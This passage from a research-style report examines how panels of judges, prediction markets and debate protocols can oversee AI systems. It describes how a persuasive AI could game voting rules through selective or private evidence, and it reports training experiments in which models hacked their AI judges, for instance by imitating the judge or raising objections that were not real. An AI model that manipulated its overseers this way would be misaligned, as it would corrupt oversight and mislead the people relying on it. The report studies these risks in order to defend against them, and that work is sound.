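Results varied widely around the averages. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on questions about justice, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Comparing the last judgement with the first also cannot show how much of the gain came from the trader's arguments rather than from extra rounds of reasoning. The stopping rule was loose enough that predictions of 0.42, 0.58 and 0.45 would count as settled, even though they cross the midpoint. These models are now old, and Gho and colleagues found the biggest gains in mid-sized models, which had more room to improve than the largest ones.

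The market maker gave the final judgement itself, and the researchers scored it against the benchmarks' answer keys. No human judges took part, so the experiment left out the part of Hubinger's proposal in which a model learns to predict a human's judgement. The answer keys also gave each ethical dilemma one right answer. The study therefore cannot show how market making would handle questions on which people disagree.

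### Paying judges without an answer key

Where some markets and payment schemes have no outside answer to pay on, peer prediction pays people by comparing their reports with other people's. The crudest version pays two judges when they agree, which can punish a judge who knows something unusual. In the earlier drug-interaction example, 90% of doctors call safe tablets safe, but 60% also call dangerous ones safe. A doctor who thinks the tablets are dangerous expects 66% of colleagues to say "safe". If the developer pays for agreement, that doctor is nearly twice as likely to get paid for saying "safe" as for honestly saying "dangerous".

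In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better version, which uses each judge's report to predict what another judge will say. If the doctor reports "unsafe", the system forecasts a 66% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will say "safe". If the doctor reports "safe", it forecasts 78%. The more accurate the forecast, the more the doctor is paid. A doctor who believes the tablets are dangerous can expect a squared error of 0.224 from an honest report and 0.239 from a false one, so honesty pays slightly better as long as colleagues are honest too. The surprisingly popular rule also uses predictions about other people's answers.

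But doctors can earn even more if they all ignore the question and always say "safe". The answer forecast at 78% then occurs every time, and the forecast's squared error falls to 0.048. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same answer whatever they believe. Later schemes make it less profitable, usually by comparing reports across many questions.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build the comparison into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else gets a score for how much their forecast improved on the one before it, with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If a forecaster changes the probability from q₀ to q₁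 and the final forecast is r, the score is

r ln(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)).

A doctor who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% scores 0.17 if the market closes at 80%, and −0.17 if it closes at 40%. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, everyone scores zero, so this uninformative equilibrium yields a lower score than honest forecasting.

The last forecaster has seen the most information, but an earlier one may try to mislead them. Placing enough forecasters between the two, each with independent information, removes most of a false report's influence. For doctors who each read the evidence as either "safe" or "unsafe" and are right 70% of the time, the paper's formula requires the last forecaster to have at least six pieces of information that the earlier one lacked. A developer with trusted specialists could also have them forecast last.

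Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have information that is independent once the true answer is fixed. Doctors who all learned the same outdated guideline violate the last condition. The last forecaster may then confirm the earlier forecasters' mistake, and the market will pay all of them for it.

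On a question of values, the last forecast can't be a proxy for the true answer, because there isn't one. A cautious doctor who expects most later forecasters to be less cautious has a reason to forecast approval of advice that the doctor rejects.

The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of markets that pay traders according to the market's own prices, and describes such a market as a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a 2019 project that used a market to forecast whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took longer than expected, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had expected payment based on the real results, so this success is weak evidence about markets that never get an outside answer. Srinivasan and colleagues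 give a theoretical reason to expect honesty, but they call for experiments to test it and report that related schemes have had mixed results in tests.

### How real markets settle disputes

Even a market about public events sometimes needs judges. Polymarket, a large prediction market, lets anyone propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, the market pays out. A first dispute, which requires an equal bond, leads to a new proposal. A second dispute sends the question to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote after a debate of one or two days. According to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, they can vote "yes", "no", "too early" or "unknown", so they can decline to choose a side.

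Each holder has as many votes as tokens, so the outcome can depend on very few people. In June 2026, Polymarket users disagreed over a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The outcome depended on anonymous token holders, nine of whom controlled half the votes. The dispute was about the meaning of "permanent", and holding tokens gives nobody special knowledge of that. In such a case, a trader who wants to profit has to forecast how a few large holders will read the contract.

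Voters may also have money on the result. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. These findings establish a conflict of interest, but not how often it changed a result. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. An oversight market could avoid the conflict by barring its judges from trading.

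Kleros, an online court, also uses tokens. People stake them for a chance to serve as jurors, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose part of their stake. Kleros argues that the honest answer is the easiest one for strangers to coordinate on, much as two people who must meet in New York without a plan might both go to Times Square at noon. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects that people rarely go to court when the answer is obvious. If jurors believe that most of the others share a prejudice or a mistake, they have a financial reason to vote the same way.

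A party who loses in Kleros can appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so juries grow from three to seven to fifteen. If jurors are independent and each is right 70% of the time, this raises the majority's accuracy from 78% to 87% and then 95%. If each is right only 40% of the time, it lowers accuracy from 35% to 29% and then 21%. The last appeal also determines who gains and loses tokens in the earlier rounds, so jurors have to guess what a larger jury would decide. This discourages them from going along with a mistake that only their own small jury would make, but not with one that most jurors share.

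### Prices and reasons

A prediction market gives an overseer a price but not the traders' reasons, so the overseer can't check them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could go wrong when an AI agent is trained on an overseer's approval of each step. In the paper's simulated loan task, an agent can secretly include an applicant's nationality in a summary to get a higher reward later. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the trick and correctly forecast a high reward, without anyone mentioning that the trick was unintended. The overseer would then approve the step and reinforce behaviour they did not understand.

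Supporters of market making can reply that the exchange does produce reasons, which are the arguments that shifted the prediction. A panel can read these arguments and see from the size of each shift which ones mattered. Hubinger also suggests that the arguer could cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time could then check the sum of a long list by adding the predictor's totals for each half. One commenter objected that the judge would have to trust those totals, and that wrong answers can support each other. A predictor that outputs 2 + 5 = 8 could defend it with 8 − 5 = 2. The method is safest when every claim is supported by a simpler one that somebody can check, which is easier to arrange in arithmetic than in medicine.

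But the developer discards the arguer after training, and Hubinger does not expect it to be very useful by then. The version that predicts whole texts could give an explanation, but it would be a prediction of what a doctor would write, not an account of how the model reached its answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that forecasters could buy relevant information through a market like theirs, which would give people a reason to supply it.

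The developer can also check a predictor's record by putting a random sample of questions to a real panel. If about 60% of doctors accept the advice when the predictor forecasts 60%, it is good at forecasting doctors' judgments, though those judgments may still be wrong. The panel needs to see the strongest argument on each side to find out why the doctors disagree, and reading those arguments takes some of the time that the forecast was meant to save.

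## How a persuasive AI can exploit the voting rule

When five doctors split three to two over the ibuprofen advice, the AI system under supervision may have caused the split. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and the aggregation rule determines what is rewarded. Under majority rule, an argument that persuades any three doctors earns the same reward whether it is sound or misleading, so training can make misleading arguments more common even if the system has no intention to deceive.

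### Choosing evidence to win votes

Even a persuader who never lies can gain a lot by choosing which evidence to collect. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a group to approve a proposal. The politician chooses a test of the proposal and must report the result truthfully. The voters know how the test works, update their beliefs correctly and vote.

An AI system that is rewarded whenever a doctor approves its advice, and that chooses which safety checks to run, can get more approvals from a lax check than from a perfect one. If the doctor starts out 30% sure that the advice is safe and needs to be 50% sure to approve it, a perfect check leads to approval 30% of the time. Out of 100 pieces of advice, a laxer check might pass all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A pass then makes the doctor exactly 50% sure, so the doctor approves 60% of the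 time.

In general, if the starting belief is *p* and the pivotal judge's threshold is *t*, the highest probability of approval is

p / t.

This follows because all safe advice passes, so the judge's belief after a pass is *p* divided by the probability of a pass. The persuader can lower that belief only to *t*. If *p* is already at least *t*, the judge approves without any evidence.

If three doctors vote, with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%, the pivotal judge depends on the voting rule. It is the most lenient doctor if one vote is enough, the middle one under majority rule and the strictest under unanimity.

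| Votes needed | Pivotal judge's threshold | Advice approved | Share of approved advice that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Two of three | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| All three | 70% | 43% | 30% |

Moving from majority rule to unanimity reduces unsafe approvals from 20% of all advice to 13%, and the panel still approves all the safe advice. By contrast, the panels that voted independently on fixed evidence rejected most safe advice under unanimity. Here the evidence improves under the stricter rule, because weaker evidence would no longer be enough for approval.

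The formula makes the strong assumptions that the advice is either safe or unsafe, and that the judges share a starting belief, see the same result and know nothing else about the advice. It also assumes that a judge exactly at the threshold approves, and that the persuader commits to a check before seeing its result and gains from approval whether or not the advice is safe. A system that could run several checks and report only the favourable results might win approval more often than the formula allows, especially if the judges did not know it was doing this. An opponent in a debate could make persuasion harder by running the checks that the first system avoided.

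Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the persuader's influence always leaves a majority of voters no better off, and sometimes worse off. In the example, the middle doctor gains nothing, because each approval comes at exactly the 60% confidence that makes approving and rejecting equally good. The strictest doctor loses, and only the most lenient one gains. Even that doctor would gain more under unanimity, which brings fewer approvals but makes each one more trustworthy. They also prove that every voter prefers unanimity if the voters agree on how the possible situations rank from worst to best for the proposal and would all vote the same way once they knew the truth.

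### When judges want different things

Judges with conflicting interests can be easier to persuade as a panel than one at a time. Alonso and Câmara give an example that fits three doctors with different patients. A change to the chatbot would help one doctor's patients and harm the other two doctors' patients, and each doctor is equally likely to be the one whose patients benefit. A doctor values the change at +1.1 if their own patients benefit and at −1 if not. Without evidence, each doctor expects a value of (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 and votes against the change. If they knew whose patients would benefit, the other two doctors would still vote it down.

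The persuader can instead run a check that names one doctor who would lose and reveals nothing else. The other two then each have an even chance of winning, expect to gain 0.05 and vote for the change. This happens whichever doctor the check names, so the change always passes two to one, even though all three doctors expected to lose from it before the check. If one doctor decided alone, that doctor would need to be about 48% sure of winning, so by the formula the persuader would succeed only 70% of the time.

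Unanimity would block this change because at least one of the three doctors must expect to lose, since their combined gain is always negative. But it would also block good advice if one doctor rejects everything that does not mention a pharmacist, whatever the evidence. Alonso and Câmara describe a trade-off in which a stricter rule leads to better evidence but may reject too much. If a majority would reject the proposal without evidence, and voters rank the possible situations in the same order but would still disagree about some of them with full knowledge, then a majority prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority, though some voters may no longer want unanimity.

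### Showing each judge something different

In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) model a persuader who can show each voter different evidence. Under unanimity, private evidence is no more effective than public evidence, because the persuader still has to satisfy the most demanding voters. If each voter cares about a separate aspect of the proposal and sees evidence only on that aspect, the persuader may do best to tell the strictest voters, whom Bardhi and Guo call "information guards", the full truth about the aspects they care about. More lenient voters then approve because the strict ones have.

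A persuader can use private evidence to guarantee approval under every other voting rule, if the evidence each voter sees can depend on all the aspects. The persuader exploits the pivotal reasoning that makes jurors vote strategically. On a panel of five doctors under majority rule, the AI system could recommend approval to all five nearly all the time, and to exactly three on rare occasions when the advice is safe. A single doctor's vote can change the outcome only on those rare occasions, so a doctor who considers only the cases where their vote matters will always follow the recommendation.

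Doctors who vote for what they believe would resist this, but private evidence can still mislead them. If all five need to be 50% sure that the advice is safe and they see the same evidence, the system wins approval 60% of the time. With private evidence, out of 100 cases, it could reassure all five doctors in the 30 safe ones and a random three in 50 of the 70 unsafe ones. Each doctor would then be reassured in 30 safe cases and 30 unsafe ones, making them just sure enough to approve, and the panel would approve 80% of the advice. Every safe approval would be unanimous and every unsafe one would be three to two, but majority rule ignores the margin, which is the only information that distinguishes them.

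The simplest protection is to show all the judges the same material, as most debate protocols do. A protocol that gives each judge a separate conversation with an AI assistant lacks this protection unless the judges can compare what the assistant told them.

### Errors that judges share

Real judges also respond to how an argument is presented, which these models leave out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who committed a crime in a short detective story. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical arguments. These styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), and could help either the true answer or the false one.

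Liu and colleagues used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI models and had moved none the other way. The 8.6-point figure therefore describes arguments selected for their persuasiveness, though training can also select for persuasive arguments. The debaters did not tailor their arguments to individual judges, so a system that knew its judges might be more persuasive. The study trained no debaters, so it does not show how often these tactics would emerge in training.

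A panel can magnify such a small shift, and larger panels magnify it more, by the same arithmetic that amplifies slight competence. If judges would otherwise split evenly, and the style raises each judge's chance of choosing the favoured side to 58.6%, a majority of five independent judges chooses that side 66% of the time. With 101 judges, the figure rises to 96%.

Only 30% of the judges who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side when asked afterwards. Of those who did, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. On a panel of five, there would be an 83% chance that at least one judge could identify it, but only a 16% chance that a majority could. A protocol could therefore ask each judge separately whether an argument seemed manipulative, and send the case for review if any of them says yes. This rule might produce many false alarms, and some judges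 may have identified the right side by luck.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, argues that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper calls for solutions to judge hacking and suggests that diverse juries could reduce the risk. It also argues that a protocol should be robust in the worst case, whichever claim a debater steers the judge towards. A recursive debate ends on one narrow claim, and a dishonest debater can influence which one, so even a judge who is right about 95% of claims may be exploitable. If the debater could choose among 20 unrelated claims, there would be a 64% chance that such a judge is wrong about at least one.

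Diversity among judges matters because the debater must find a claim that enough of them get wrong. If five judges each misjudge 5% of claims independently, the chance that at least one of 20 claims fools a majority is only about 2%. If all five misjudge the same claims, the chance is 64%, the same as with one judge.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata raise four questions about how to design a jury for debate:

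- Can a protocol rely on the confidence that judges report?
- How diverse should the jury be?
- Should its members talk to each other?
- Should it combine people with AI judges?

Carro and colleagues offer their panel experiments as preliminary answers, but their debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for claims the panel would misjudge. The experiments therefore measured average accuracy, not how accurate a panel would be against a debater looking for its weaknesses.

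### What happens in training

The clearest evidence that training produces judge hacking comes from experiments with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right and did not change during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

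The judge gave eight verdicts on every solution, and the reward was the share of those verdicts in favour. This is a vote-share rule with a panel of eight copies of one judge, so it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

When the trained model simply presented its solutions to the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Early in training, the model began adding comments that imitated the judge or another participant, and by the end nearly every solution contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

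Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it with the share of votes against each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

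The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did so, because only votes against a solution earned it a reward. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, again with an AI judge, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

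In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested 12 pairings of small, now old, AI models with AI judges on school mathematics. The judges' approval rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but the models showed no detectable gain in accuracy on new problems. In one pairing, approval rose from 57% to 91% as accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With one of the weakest judges, approval reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less, but this pattern is tentative because there were only 12 pairings.

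These results suggest a risk in weighted voting. A developer might base the weights on each judge's accuracy before training, but training then changes the answers the judges see, and the change may be greatest where a heavily weighted judge is weak. The developer would need to measure accuracy again as training proceeds.

None of these experiments trained an AI system against a panel of people. Human judges might notice crude tricks that work on small models, but they would also tire and learn to trust a system that is usually right. Judge hacking is also easier to define in mathematics, which has definite answers. It is harder to define when doctors disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, because winning over the less cautious doctors is not in itself a deception.

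### Making a panel harder to exploit

A developer can draw the judges at random after the AI system has finished its argument, so that the system cannot target particular people. Suppose one of the three doctors, whose thresholds are 50%, 60% and 70%, is chosen at random to decide. Evidence aimed at the most lenient doctor would satisfy only that doctor, and would do so 60% of the time. That doctor has a one-in-three chance of being chosen, so the evidence would win approval 20% of the time. Evidence aimed at the middle doctor would win approval 33% of the time, and at the strictest, 43%. The system therefore does best by aiming at the strictest doctor, as it would under unanimity, even though only one doctor votes.

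This protection disappears if the strictest judge is too hard to satisfy. If the strictest doctor's threshold were 95% instead of 70%, evidence aimed at that doctor would win only 32% of the time, and the persuader would do better to aim at the middle doctor. Random selection also cannot remove a blind spot that the whole pool shares, and it has not been tested against a system trained to persuade human judges.

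Hiding the judges' identities and opinions should also make targeting harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's persona instead of the one they had favoured beforehand. Carro and colleagues hid their judges' beliefs from the debaters, but did not test whether this helped. Even when this information is hidden in each debate, a model can learn a judge's weaknesses from its training rewards alone, as happened with the unchanging judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

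Developers could rotate judges and keep a reserve panel whose verdicts never affect training. If the training panel's approval rises much faster than the reserve panel's, the system has probably learned to please particular judges. If approval rises equally in both panels, the system may have improved, or it may be exploiting errors that both panels share. No debate training experiment with human judges seems to have used either rotation or a reserve panel.

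The way a panel combines its scores can limit the damage from one faulty judge. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove that the standard way of polling AI judges lets a single corrupted judge bias the result without limit, and they propose a more robust method. If four judges give an answer 4 points and a fifth malfunctions and gives it 100, the average is 23.2 but the median is still 4. If scores were capped at 10, the average would be only 5.2. However, the median, like majority rule, lets an AI system ignore two of the five judges if it can persuade the other three.

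Judges can also check claims instead of weighing how convincing they sound. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic made AI judges more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The study did not train the debaters to win, so it does not show whether such checking would still work if they were.

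### Treating the pattern of splits as a warning

A change in how often judges agree could reveal manipulation that no single verdict shows. The Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, contains an old precedent, a rule against convicting a defendant when the judges are unanimous. *When Consensus Acquits* interprets this rule, which can only block convictions, as a safeguard for courts that might not be free, since pressure on judges can also make them unanimous.

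A unanimous verdict is more suspicious when honest judges would rarely all agree. Suppose manipulation makes a whole panel agree on 1% of questions. If 11 independent doctors are each right 70% of the time, they would all agree on only 2% of the other questions, so about a third of their unanimous verdicts would come from manipulation. With five such doctors, the share would be about 6%. With 11 doctors who are each right 97% of the time, as they might be on easy questions, the share would be just over 1%.

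A close vote can be a warning too. In the example with private evidence, every unsafe approval was three to two. In the example with conflicting interests, every approval was two to one, with a different loser each time. A developer therefore needs a record of how judges usually vote on each subject, including who dissents, and should look for both more and less agreement than usual. Judges will also agree more often if the system has improved, so a change doesn't prove manipulation, but it is a reason to audit a sample of verdicts.

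Developers could look for these changes before training begins. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a system writes several arguments and the researchers select the one that scores best. This selection alone produced judge hacking in some cases. A similar test on a human panel could show whether splits change as the selection becomes stronger. Nobody seems to have tried this.

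Using split patterns as a warning is also untested in AI oversight, and it could fail if developers build the warning into the reward. If a system lost reward for suspicious unanimity, training would favour arguments that leave one or two judges unconvinced, and the votes would look normal. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the warning out of training and using it only to decide which verdicts to audit. But if they repeatedly adjust training until the warnings stop, they may still select a system that manipulates judges without changing the usual pattern of votes.
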